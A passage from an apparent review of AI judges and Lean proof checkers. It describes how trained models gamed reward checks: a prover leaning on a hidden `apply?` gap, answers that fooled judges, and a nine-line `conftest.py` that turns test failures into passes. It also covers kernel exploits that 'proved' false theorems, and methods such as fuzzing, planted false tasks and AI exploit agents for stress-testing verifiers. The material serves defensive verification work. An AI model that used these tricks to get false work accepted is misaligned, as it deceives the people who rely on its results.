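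*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports on a small judge, fine-tuned to grade mathematics, that did well on a fixed set of answers. When researchers used it to train a model, its scores began to diverge from those of GPT-4o, their reference, after about 450 steps, and the model later collapsed. Neither the same judge without fine-tuning nor a rule-based checker showed this problem.

A judge also needs to tell correct answers from wrong ones among those it will be given. *LeanPRM* (2026) tested a small verifier that accepted about 79% of the proofs in a set where only 30% were correct. Even if it accepted every correct proof, it must have accepted at least 70% of the wrong ones. When it chose among 16 attempts, it picked a correct proof 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. A verifier of the same size with better training data reached 35.9%.

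The models that write the answers also improve, and Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' errors are harder to catch. A developer who uses the newest model as both writer and judge may therefore gain little.

Training against a stronger judge can also produce answers that fool other strong judges. In another reviewed study, researchers trained models against judges that reason before giving a verdict, and evaluated the results with a separate "gold" judge. The trained models did very well, but partly because they had learned to write answers that fooled the gold judge too, so its scores alone would have made the training look successful.

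Developers can repair known weaknesses in an AI judge. When one team retrained a judge on the contentless answers that had fooled it, the average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and training no longer collapsed. A new search still found contentless answers that retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

Even a very accurate judge depends on its marking scheme. In a medical experiment from the same review, a weak judge increasingly gave the model credit for criteria it had not met. A strong judge did not show this trend. Yet when other judges compared the answers without the marking scheme, they preferred those from before training on 78.4% of the questions. The strong judge had applied the scheme more accurately, but the scheme left out things that made the answers good.

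## Proof checkers under AI-generated proofs

Among the checks in everyday use, a formal proof checker is the strongest candidate for safe use on AI output, because it should reject a faulty proof no matter who wrote it or how many attempts came before. Lean is by far the most popular proof checker for AI-written mathematics, but in 2026 people and AI systems found several ways to make it accept false theorems. The ones that became public relied on faults in the software, not an error in Lean's logic.

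### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean theorem has a statement and a proof. A very short one is

`theorem plus_zero (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by simp`

The part before `:=` is the statement, which says that adding zero to a natural number n leaves it unchanged. The part after it is the proof. It tells Lean to run `simp`, a program that simplifies expressions. Lean users call such programs tactics. Lean processes the line in four stages:

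1. The elaborator, a large and complicated program, translates the statement into Lean's basic logical language and fills in everything that the notation leaves out.
2. It runs the tactics, which construct a complete proof in the same language.
3. The kernel checks every step of this proof against Lean's rules and adds the theorem to a list of established results.
4. Lean saves the list in a file, so that later proofs can use the theorem without checking it again.

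*Lecture 14* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), from the notes for an MIT course, describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. But the code around the kernel also matters, because users can change almost all of it. Mathematicians define their own notation and write their own tactics, and a Lean file can run any program while Lean processes it. A hostile file could redefine what `theorem` does, so that the text on the screen no longer matches what the kernel checks. It could also add a theorem to Lean's list of accepted theorems without sending it to the kernel, or tamper with Lean itself.

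### What each check assumes

The Lean Language Reference recommends a series of increasingly strict checks, depending on whether a proof might be malicious in the sense described earlier.

| Check | What it adds | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue tick marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a complete proof of this theorem | Imported files are honest and contain no false axioms |
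| Listing the axioms | The theorem does not rely on unfinished proofs or extra axioms | The authors of imported files are honest |
| Rechecking saved files with lean4checker | No theorem has bypassed the kernel | The saved files are well formed, and no code has tampered with the computer or the statement's meaning |
| Comparator with several kernels | The theorem matches a statement that the user supplied separately, and every kernel accepts the proof | Comparator and its sandbox work, no bug affects every kernel, and Lean's logic is sound |

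All four checks also assume that the formal statement means what the user thinks it means.

The second check is necessary because authors can write `sorry` in place of a proof they have not finished. Lean then accepts the missing part without proof, as an axiom. If a theorem relies on another theorem that contains `sorry`, the blue ticks still appear, but the command `#print axioms` lists an axiom called `sorryAx`. A normal proof uses at most three axioms, all standard parts of Lean's logic.

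Comparator is for proofs whose authors may be hostile. The user first writes a challenge file, which contains the statement with `sorry` as its proof. The submitter supplies a file with the same statement and a real proof. According to the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then does the following:

1. It processes the submission in a sandbox, which limits what the submission's programs can do to the computer.
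2. It exports the statement and the complete proof as plain data, which contain no programs.
3. It checks that the statement, and every definition the statement uses, is the same in both files.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It runs the kernel on the exported proof.

If a user compiles the submission outside the sandbox before checking it, the submission's programs run and may alter the challenge file.

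With the setting `--paranoid`, Comparator runs several kernels. Besides the official one, Lean now comes with two independent kernels, nanoda, which is written in Rust, and lean4lean, which is written in Lean and partly verified by its developers. Lean also includes con-leche and con-ron, two kernels that their developers have proved correct.

### What trained models exploited

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, produced proofs that relied on a Lean bug. The proofs used `apply?`, a command that searches for theorems that might help with the current step. A mathematician uses it while working and then replaces it with whatever it finds. If it stays in the finished proof, Lean treats it like `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, and normally gives a warning. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug could suppress that warning.

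*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) identified at least three such proofs among those DeepSeek had claimed. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and two were for problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest. *LeanTree* (2025) names the two Putnam problems and calls both proofs incorrect.

It is less certain that training taught the model this trick. DeepSeek's researchers noticed that a small version of the model outperformed one almost a hundred times larger on certain problems, and described this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning. *LeanTree* suggests that the small version may have learned to exploit `apply?` while the large one had not. This is plausible, since a proof that appeared complete would have earned a reward, but it was inferred from finished proofs rather than measured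 during training.

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes another attempt by the small version, which looks like an orderly proof by induction. At the hard step, it tries several tactics and falls back on `apply?` when they fail. The proof compiled and passed a scan for the word "sorry", but listing its axioms revealed `sorryAx`. The software that reported the results had relied on a less thorough check, and the kernel had not accepted a false proof.

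*NanoProof* (2026) reports a similar problem with the Lean REPL, a tool that lets other programs send Lean one command at a time. The tool did not have the kernel check everything that the tactics produced, so it accepted 12 incorrect proofs of miniF2F problems from a model trained to write proofs. The tool's developers later made it check the full proof after each tactic, which removed all of these false positives. The NanoProof researchers also check every finished proof directly in Lean.

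### A corrupted number in January

The exploits of 2026 reached the kernel itself. In January, Hanson posted a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem on Lean's public discussion forum (*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, 2026). It used a small program to give the kernel a corrupted number, −4,294,967,296, labelled as a natural number. Natural numbers cannot be negative, and the kernel's fast arithmetic code was not designed to handle negative ones. The code evaluated the number as neither greater than 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 nor less than or equal to it. This is a contradiction, and in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

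The list of axioms showed nothing unusual. Lean4checker found no problem, and neither did SafeVerify, a tool that compares a submission with the statement it should prove. Both tools read Lean's saved files, which preserve the corrupted number. Comparator rejected the proof because it first exports the proof as text. The export turned the corrupted number into 4,294,967,296, a valid natural number for which the proof fails.

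Hanson was not trying to deceive anyone. The post included the code, explained which tools it fooled and warned the people behind a website that offered bounties for proofs. That site used only play money at the time. SafeVerify's developer published a fix within six hours.

Henrik Böving, a developer of Comparator, argued in the same discussion that attackers could probably corrupt the saved files in many other ways. An attacker can use such a file to put arbitrary data into the memory of a checker that loads it. Böving thinks that Lean's everyday software is fast because it is built on the assumption that users mean well, and that only a separate checker can do without that assumption.

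### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification, published a Lean "disproof" written with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

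The fault was in how the kernel handled inductive types, which are defined by the ways of building their members. A list, for instance, is either empty or an item followed by another list. Definitions can be nested, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. To check a nested definition, the kernel generates a simpler one without the nesting. If a type took a parameter that none of its parts used, that parameter disappeared from the simpler definition, so the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An attacker could supply an invalid expression and use it to derive a contradiction.

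Lean's elaborator would have caught the invalid expression, so the attack used a program to send the definition directly to the kernel. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) confirms that the exploit worked even with Comparator. Exporting the proof did not help, because this time the fault was in the kernel's rules for accepting definitions.

Nanoda did check the neglected place, but an unrelated bug let the invalid expression through. The checker did not verify the name of the type when a proof extracted one part of a larger object. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before the Lean bug was reported, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but, according to the postmortem, could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

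According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, published on the website of Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers proposed a fix within an hour.

Kumar apparently meant the disproof as a stunt. He was launching a company that uses Candle, a verified proof checker he had helped to write. People who reviewed the disproof could see that it was a cheat, but someone who relied only on the checkers' verdicts would not have known.

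### More bugs in August and September

AI systems were finding other bugs in the kernel at about the same time. Three days before Kumar's disproof, the developers had fixed one that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect Comparator, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). The developers then examined the kernel more closely. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists several more soundness fixes, including one for a second bug that could get past Comparator when it ran only the official kernel.

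OpenAI's internal models found another way to derive a contradiction. The kernel often checks whether two expressions are equal, and it cached earlier results to save time. If it had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it treated A and C as equal. But the kernel's test misses some true equalities, so its result for A and C could depend on which pairs it had compared before. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to construct two separate false proofs, both of which Nanoda rejected.

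Nanoda missed at least one false proof that summer. *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) describes a bug in how the kernel decided whether an expression was a proposition. When the kernel could not tell, it treated the expression as not a proposition instead of reporting an error. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof, though the developers believe lean4lean would have rejected it.

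The same release fixed two faults outside the kernel's logical rules. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a counter could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. Older versions of GMP, the arithmetic library whose primality test Albrecht and colleagues had fooled, could produce wrong results in rare cases. Even a perfectly designed kernel depends on such components, which are part of its trusted base.

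OpenAI reported these bugs to Lean's developers, and its agent's exploits were evidently part of that work. The company has not made public whether it first found the bugs by looking for them or by noticing that a model in training had earned undeserved rewards. Knowing this would help a lot in estimating how often ordinary training produces such attacks.

### A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits in the margin

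In September, Anthropic published a genuine formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a community project to formalise the same theorem since 2024, compiled the code and checked it.

The security company Trail of Bits soon had a much shorter "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its engineers found a bug in Lean's function for extracting part of a piece of text while trying out a new method of AI code review with GPT-5.6. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the bug appears when a program requests one byte at an astronomically distant position. Lean's logical definition of the function gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the entire original text.

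This difference matters because Lean allows proofs by native evaluation. The kernel can do a calculation by applying its rules one at a time, which is slow. With native evaluation, Lean compiles the calculation into an ordinary program, runs it and accepts the answer as an axiom. The false proof used the kernel to show that the extracted text was empty and native evaluation to show that it was not. It then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from this contradiction, and the editor showed blue ticks.

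The kernel had worked correctly, but the user's proof had introduced a false axiom. Listing the proof's axioms exposed the trick, because the list included a fourth axiom with "native" in its name. Comparator would also reject the proof unless the user had permitted that axiom. Some legitimate tactics use native evaluation to save time, but it adds the whole compiler to the trusted base.

Trail of Bits presented the proof as a joke after reporting the bug. Lean's developers fixed the dangerous part about three hours after the report and the remaining disagreement five days after it.

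Whether a user would have caught these false proofs depended on which check they ran. Listing the axioms was enough to catch the September proof, but catching the January proof required Comparator, and the Collatz disproof required an additional, up-to-date kernel. These incidents don't show how often AI models submit false proofs without being asked to, because people published these proofs to demonstrate a flaw or attract attention.

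### Smaller kernels and more kernels

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz affair in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic. He was careful not to gloat, since people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. The title question is about how much code users have to trust.

Isabelle follows the design of Edinburgh LCF, a system developed between 1975 and 1985. As *50 years of proof assistants* explains, the kernel defines a special type for theorems, and the programming language ensures that only the kernel's inference rules can create an object of that type. Isabelle's code for lists and trees, for example, is outside the kernel and derives their properties from simpler principles. A bug in that code may make a definition fail, but it cannot by itself produce a false theorem. Lean's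 kernel handles inductive types like these directly, and its failure in July was in that part of the kernel.

The argument for a smaller kernel is strong because people can examine a short program more thoroughly than a long one. But deriving everything from simple principles takes extra work, and a small kernel can still contain an error. The older design also did not require storing complete proofs. This saved memory, which was scarce at the time, but a second checker cannot recheck a proof that was not stored. Lean produces complete proofs, so several kernels can check them.

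Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for checking a proof with several kernels: a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. The Collatz disproof partly supports this, since it needed two unrelated bugs. However, lean4lean shared the Lean bug because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel, and both the official kernel and nanoda accepted the false proof in August. Like the AI judges that Kohli studied, kernels are less independent than their number suggests, because their developers follow the same rules, sometimes copy each other's solutions and may overlook the same difficult cases.

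The two approaches can also work together. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, wrote lean-inductive-models, a tool that translates Lean's inductive types into simpler ones. It caught both false proofs that OpenAI's agent had based on remembered equalities.

### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November, was a much harder test of these methods. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that it contains 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. No ordinary paper accompanied it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge on presenting the argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

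The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. Their joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full, applies four criteria that a blog about Lean had published eight days before the proof's release:

- The statement is correct. It comes from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory have examined it carefully.
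- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- The code proves the correct statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and contains the statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools, Comparator and a function of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
- The proof is valid. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several kernels by other developers accepted the exported proof.

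The kernels worked on an inert export that contains only definitions and proofs, so any hostile program in the 17 million lines would have been left out. This prevents attacks like Hanson's, but a kernel's own rules could still contain a bug. Con-leche and con-ron address that risk. Their developers have a formal proof that these kernels cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. The Collatz disproof had not passed any checker with such a guarantee.

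A proof that a kernel is correct does not cover the computer that runs it, and the proof's specification of the kernel could be wrong. But an undetected error in the Riemann proof would now have to get past two verified kernels as well as the others. The kernels differ in their programming languages and much of their code, so their agreement is far better evidence than a single verdict.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a detailed log of the checks. Nanoda accepted the proof in just under 28 minutes and con-leche in a little over three. Lean4lean passed all 175,187 files, though five passed only after Sutherland raised the limit on the number of steps. The proof uses only the three standard axioms. Sutherland also used the proof to derive other statements already known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This tests whether the formal statement is correct, since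 a wrong definition would probably have made some of those derivations fail.

*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some of Sutherland's checks were still running on 22 November, including a recheck of the entire export by the official kernel. The joint statement had already listed the official kernel among the checkers that accepted the exported proof, presumably because someone else had finished that check. The official kernel had also already checked the theorems when the code was compiled. Mathematicians now mainly need to understand the proof.

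### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

None of this helps if the formal statement differs from the intended one. Comparator's documentation gives an example of a challenge that anyone can meet without doing any mathematics. Suppose a user wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and writes the challenge as

`RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution`

The submitter has to define `ChallengeSolution` and prove that it is equivalent (↔) to `RiemannHypothesis`. The user expects the definition to be either `True` or `False`, but the submitter can define it as `RiemannHypothesis`. Every statement is equivalent to itself, so the proof takes one step and every kernel correctly accepts it.

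Axiom Math's tool has the same gap for problems that ask for "all x with property P". For yes-or-no questions, a user can close the gap by accepting only `True` or `False`. No such simple rule separates a useful description of a set from a restatement of the question, so the documentation says that a second verifier, possibly a human, must always check answers of this kind.

Less obvious errors are common in the problems that developers use to train and test AI provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. Their automatic tools produced 4,833 warnings and in 398 cases proved that something was wrong, for instance by finding numbers that made the supposed theorem false. Many of the other warnings concern possible hazards, and several versions contain the same problems, so these figures do not give an error rate.

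Some errors come from Lean's conventions. Every operation must return a value, so division by zero gives zero, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, which makes (2 − 3) + 3 equal 3 instead of 2. A problem that looks right to a mathematician can therefore be false in its formal version.

Other errors make a theorem true for the wrong reason. One problem about repeating patterns was supposed to assume that N was the smallest period, but the formal version defined a period in a way that made this assumption impossible to meet. A prover could derive a contradiction from the assumption and then prove anything, without using any mathematics about patterns. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also found formal versions that left out half of a problem, such as an inequality without the question of when equality holds.

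An impossible problem makes a model look weaker than it is, while an incomplete or contradictory one makes it look stronger. The second kind can do more damage in training, because the model is rewarded for finding contradictory assumptions.

Even specialists find it difficult to decide what counts as an error. One of the audit's examples is a textbook exercise about linear maps whose formal version omits the condition that a vector space has finite dimension. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this condition essential, but the result also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms. The formal version is therefore true and more general than the exercise.

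### When the paper and the code differ

A formal proof of the right statement may also fail to support the written argument published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT-6 a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². The model silently corrected the factorisation and produced a valid proof, so the successful check did not reveal the error in the original.

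They then examined the paper and Lean code that OpenAI published in September 2026 for its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. At one point, the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean theorems require m + 5, which is a weaker result with a somewhat different proof. Another estimate also differs in both form and proof between the paper and the code.

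Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But mathematicians who want to use an intermediate result from the paper cannot rely on the Lean check and need to examine that result themselves.

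Better translation software could reduce the problem, but another program cannot simply certify every translation. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than Turing's problem of deciding whether a program will stop.

### A wager on the next false proof

In September 2026, two people who work with formal proofs bet $256 on whether a false AI-generated proof would soon fool the experts. One is a formal-methods researcher with a background in security, and the other is a programmer at the Mathlib Initiative who writes Lean's extensions. The researcher wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets all of these conditions:

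- It passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it.
- They need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed, because of either a bug or a subtle error in the statement.

The loser will pay the money to a charity of the winner's choice.

The researcher expects AI companies to train ever more capable models against Lean, because they want tasks that can be graded automatically and theorem proving is the best source of them. Reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and a model that has learned to get past both the kernel and a company's monitoring systems would probably also be good at fooling human readers. Security research also shows that attackers have exploited even the physical behaviour of memory chips, and a guarantee about software does not protect against an attack that breaks its assumptions about hardware.

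The programmer agrees with much of this and expects more kernel bugs and more cheating, but disagrees about how long an exploit could remain hidden once experts were looking. Code that interferes with Lean has to call certain unusual functions, which people can search for. The exported proof contains no programs, so experts can load it safely and inspect it in many ways. An exploit that fools the kernel is also likely to cause strange behaviour elsewhere. For example, when someone converts the Collatz disproof's invalid definition back into ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel.

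The bug report came three days after the Collatz disproof was published, longer than the 48 hours in the bet. But that includes the time before anyone looked closely, and reviewers apparently recognised the trick easily. This favours the programmer, at least for a short exploit. Both bettors worry more about a small exploit inside an enormous proof. The checks on the Riemann hypothesis proof took about a day despite its size, but they were mostly mechanical and would have missed a bug that affected every kernel.

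The programmer admits to having thought less about errors in the trusted statement, and these are probably the researcher's best chance of winning. A misstated theorem needs no suspicious code and does not make any kernel behave strangely. In a famous conjecture, the error would probably be noticed, because many experts have already read the definition in Mathlib. The risk is greater when an AI system announces a new result and also supplies the definitions it needs, because experts then have to work out what the theorem says before they can tell whether it is the one they wanted.

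## How to stress-test a verifier

A stress test is a deliberate search for wrong work that a verifier accepts. The methods below are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive, so a builder who uses them in order can fix the obvious faults before paying for an AI system to look for subtle ones.

### State what the submitter can see, alter and repeat

The builder should first write down what a submitter can see, what it can alter and how many attempts it gets. What it can see and alter determines R, the set of submissions it can reach. The number of attempts determines how thoroughly it can search that set.

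Submitters can often see more than the builder intended. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, that worked on SWE-bench tasks with each project's version history in its sandbox. The model copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the human fixes in that history.

A submission can also alter more than the verifier's builder expects. SWE-bench's grader restores the known test files before running them, but it keeps any new files that a patch adds. Pytest, the program that runs the tests, automatically loads a file called `conftest.py`. Wang and colleagues show that a nine-line file with this name can change every reported failure into a pass. A builder who listed only the test files as open to tampering would have missed this attack.

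A submitter can find a fault from repeated verdicts without ever seeing the verifier's code. The statement should therefore include the number of attempts and what the submitter learns from each one. In a training run, for instance, a model might see only the problem, control only the text of its answer, and receive 128,000 verdicts.

Writing this list takes almost no effort, but it contains only what its author thought of. For example, Needham and Schroeder's list of an intruder's powers didn't cover dishonest legitimate users.

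### Fuzz the verifier with known kinds of wrong answer

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to find where it goes wrong. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied it to three kinds of verifier, which checked answers to arithmetic problems, short Python programs, and tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that a model sends to other software, for example to schedule a meeting.

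For each task, Ray wrote a loose verifier with common faults and a strict one without them. The loose arithmetic verifier accepted a response if the right number appeared before the final answer, so for 7 + 5 it would pass "12 is tempting, but the answer is 13". The loose tool-call verifier checked that the required fields were present but didn't check their values. The loose code verifier ran only the tests that the submitter could see, and also accepted a program that printed the expected result.

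Ray then generated wrong answers in categories such as contradictory answers, calls to the wrong tool, and programs that handled only the visible tests. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Task | Wrong answers per run | Accepted by the loose verifier | Accepted by the strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 87% | 0% |
| Programs | 100 | 56% | 0% |

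Sorting the answers by category helps a builder choose repairs. When Ray added checks to the arithmetic verifier one at a time, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the false-positive rate from 83% to 23%. A check for contradictory answers then made no difference, and an exact comparison of numbers removed the remaining errors. The tool-call verifier needed five additional checks. The most useful one, which compared the values in the request with the intended ones, cut the rate from 75% to 37%.

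Ray ran a search program that drew answers from a fixed pool of templates and saw only the verifiers' verdicts. It got the loose verifiers to accept a wrong answer within two attempts in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, and within four attempts in all of them. It never succeeded against the strict verifiers.

These results show that fuzzing can find faults of a known kind, but not how common such faults are, because Ray planted the faults. Ray also wrote the strict verifiers with the same list of faults in mind, so their perfect scores don't show that they are sound. A fault missing from the list would have gone unnoticed in both versions.

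Ray also tested math-verify, an existing open-source answer checker, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the right value without giving it as the final answer. They count as errors under Ray's specification, which required a marked final answer, but a different specification might allow them. A stricter checker based on SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, accepted none of the 60.

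Ray presents this as a trade-off, because the stricter checker could read only 76 of the 100 answers in the set, while math-verify could read 90. But both accepted all 40 correct answers, so strictness had no downside on this set. It would have one if a correct answer came in a format that the stricter checker could not read. A fuzzing set therefore needs correct answers in unusual formats as well as wrong answers.

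A third program, jsonschema, could not read any of the 80 wrong tool calls it was given, so it accepted none of them and had a false-positive rate of zero. Ray therefore recommends reporting a verifier's false-positive rate together with the share of inputs it can process.

### Make changes whose effect is certain

Fuzzing needs someone to label each generated answer as right or wrong. A builder can avoid this by starting from a known correct answer and changing it in a way that provably keeps or alters its meaning. The verifier has produced a false negative if it rejects 2/4 when the answer key has 1/2, and a false positive if it still accepts an answer after the builder adds 1 to a number in it.

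Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, applied 43 such changes to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers of mathematical answers. Some changes, such as adding a unit, are correct only if the verifier is specified to handle them, so Xin reported those separately. The table shows how the verifiers treated rewrites they should have accepted.

| Verifier | Accepted, of all rewrites | Gave any verdict | Accepted, of those judged |
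|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| math-verify, default setting | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| math-verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The two settings of math-verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a paper that names the library but not the setting leaves out important information. Most of the errors had trivial causes. Extra spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of the failures in the default setting. Earlier reports had blamed mathematical notation, which is much harder to fix.

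The verifier with three stages of comparison never rejected a correct answer it could process, but it gave no verdict on 12.7% of correct answers. Its numerical stage allowed an error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. When Xin tested it on answers that were off by one, it rejected all 1,081 where the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 where it was 10,000 or more. The average false-positive rate of 16% does not show this pattern. Xin did not train a model against the verifier, so we don't know whether a model would learn to exploit it.

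Builders can also transform the problem instead of the answer. Gupta and Joshi review a study of logic puzzles in which models had to work out a general rule, but the checker tested only whether their answers labeled the listed examples correctly. One trained model listed the labels instead of stating a rule on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. The researchers then used a checker that also required an answer to work on a disguised puzzle with the same logical structure, and the reported score stayed close to the true one.

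The results of this method are certain only where someone can guarantee the effect of a change. That is easy for numbers and formulas, harder for programs, and rarely possible for an essay or an informal proof. The method also tests only answers that differ slightly from a correct one, while a model may produce wrong answers that look nothing like it.

### Run independent implementations against each other

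In differential testing, a builder gives the same input to several programs that should follow the same rules. If the programs disagree, either at least one is wrong or the rules are unclear. The builder does not need to know the right verdict in advance, although knowing it makes the result easier to interpret.

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs checkers for Lean proofs on a shared set of tests. In late November 2026 it had 36 entries written in languages from Rust to COBOL, including several versions of some programs. The tests included 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 without an agreed verdict. The official kernel gave the right verdict on every valid and invalid proof. Of the 36 entries, 27 accepted no invalid proof, and the other nine accepted between one and six.

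Old bugs make good tests for new checkers. One invalid proof in the set appears to reproduce the fault, an unused parameter in a nested definition, that led to the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The official kernel now rejects this proof, but a newer checker called metalean-fast accepts it.

A checker may also decline a test, which the site does not count as an error. One entry accepted only two of the 97 invalid proofs but declined 59. The verified kernels con-leche and con-ron each declined three invalid proofs and six valid ones. Declining is safe if the user treats it as a rejection, but it makes a checker less useful, so a score needs to show declines as well as errors.

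*Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026) reports that writing the tests had already uncovered faults in two checkers by February. But some disagreements only revealed that nobody had written down the rules. For example, Nanoda accepted certain declarations labelled as theorems that did not state propositions, while the official kernel rejected them. Accepting them could not be used to prove a contradiction, but there was little besides the official kernel to serve as a specification. Nanoda's developer added the missing check.

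Differential testing cannot find an error that every program shares. Six of the nine faulty entries accepted the same invalid proof. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean, for example, as "not really an independent implementation". Differential testing can also fail when programs have unrelated bugs, as the Collatz disproof showed. Lean Kernel Arena also tests only exported proofs, so it would not detect a fault in the sandbox or in the tool that compares a theorem with the intended statement.

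A checker that works very differently from a kernel is less likely to share its faults. In *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025), a member of Lean's discussion forum asked two language models, o3 and Claude Opus 4, to read one of DeepSeek's faulty proofs without access to Lean. Both flagged that the `apply?` line proved nothing, but both rejected a valid proof because they could not follow some of its steps. A disagreement between an AI reader and a proof checker is therefore a reason to look at the proof, but it is not evidence of a bug on its own.

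### Plant tasks that nobody can do honestly

Impossible tasks can test a verifier, because any solution it accepts reveals a fault. GasStationManager proposed adding false theorems to the problems used to train AI provers. During training, a prover that exploits a bug in the proof checker earns a reward, and the developers may never find out. If the checker accepted a proof of a false theorem, they would know there was a bug.

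Developers can also include both a statement and its negation among the statements to be proved. At most one is true, so a checker that accepts proofs of both has a fault. This works even for open problems, where nobody knows which is true. For programming tasks, developers can similarly include a test that contradicts the task description, like those Jose and Stastny used to teach a model to cheat. A program that passes such a test cannot have followed the description.

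Suppose a model has learned a trick that works on any theorem and uses it in 1% of its attempts at planted tasks. After 300 attempts at these tasks, there is a 95% chance that the trick has been detected at least once. This calculation assumes that the model treats planted tasks like any others. In the same discussion, Jason Rute pointed out that a language model might not even try to prove an obviously false statement, so planted statements need to look plausible.

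GasStationManager also worried that if developers discard every model that falls into a trap and keep the others, they may end up with models that exploit the checker but avoid the traps. The traps would then be in adversarial use too. Repairing the checker after each alarm is safer, because it removes the fault for every later model.

Planted tasks expose faults in the checker but not errors in the specification, such as a theorem with contradictory assumptions. The forum discussion was only a proposal, so it provides no evidence of how often planted tasks would catch a real model.

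### Set a capable AI to search for failures

The earlier methods depend on people to think of the errors. An AI system can read a verifier's code, form its own ideas about where it might fail and try them out. Wang and colleagues built such a system, BenchJack, which directs a coding agent through three stages:

1. It studies how the benchmark runs and scores tasks, and notes every place where the grader handles something that the agent can influence.
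2. It looks for flaws, using a list of known types and ordinary programs that scan code for suspicious patterns.
3. It writes an exploit that aims for the highest possible score without solving any tasks, then runs it to confirm that it works.

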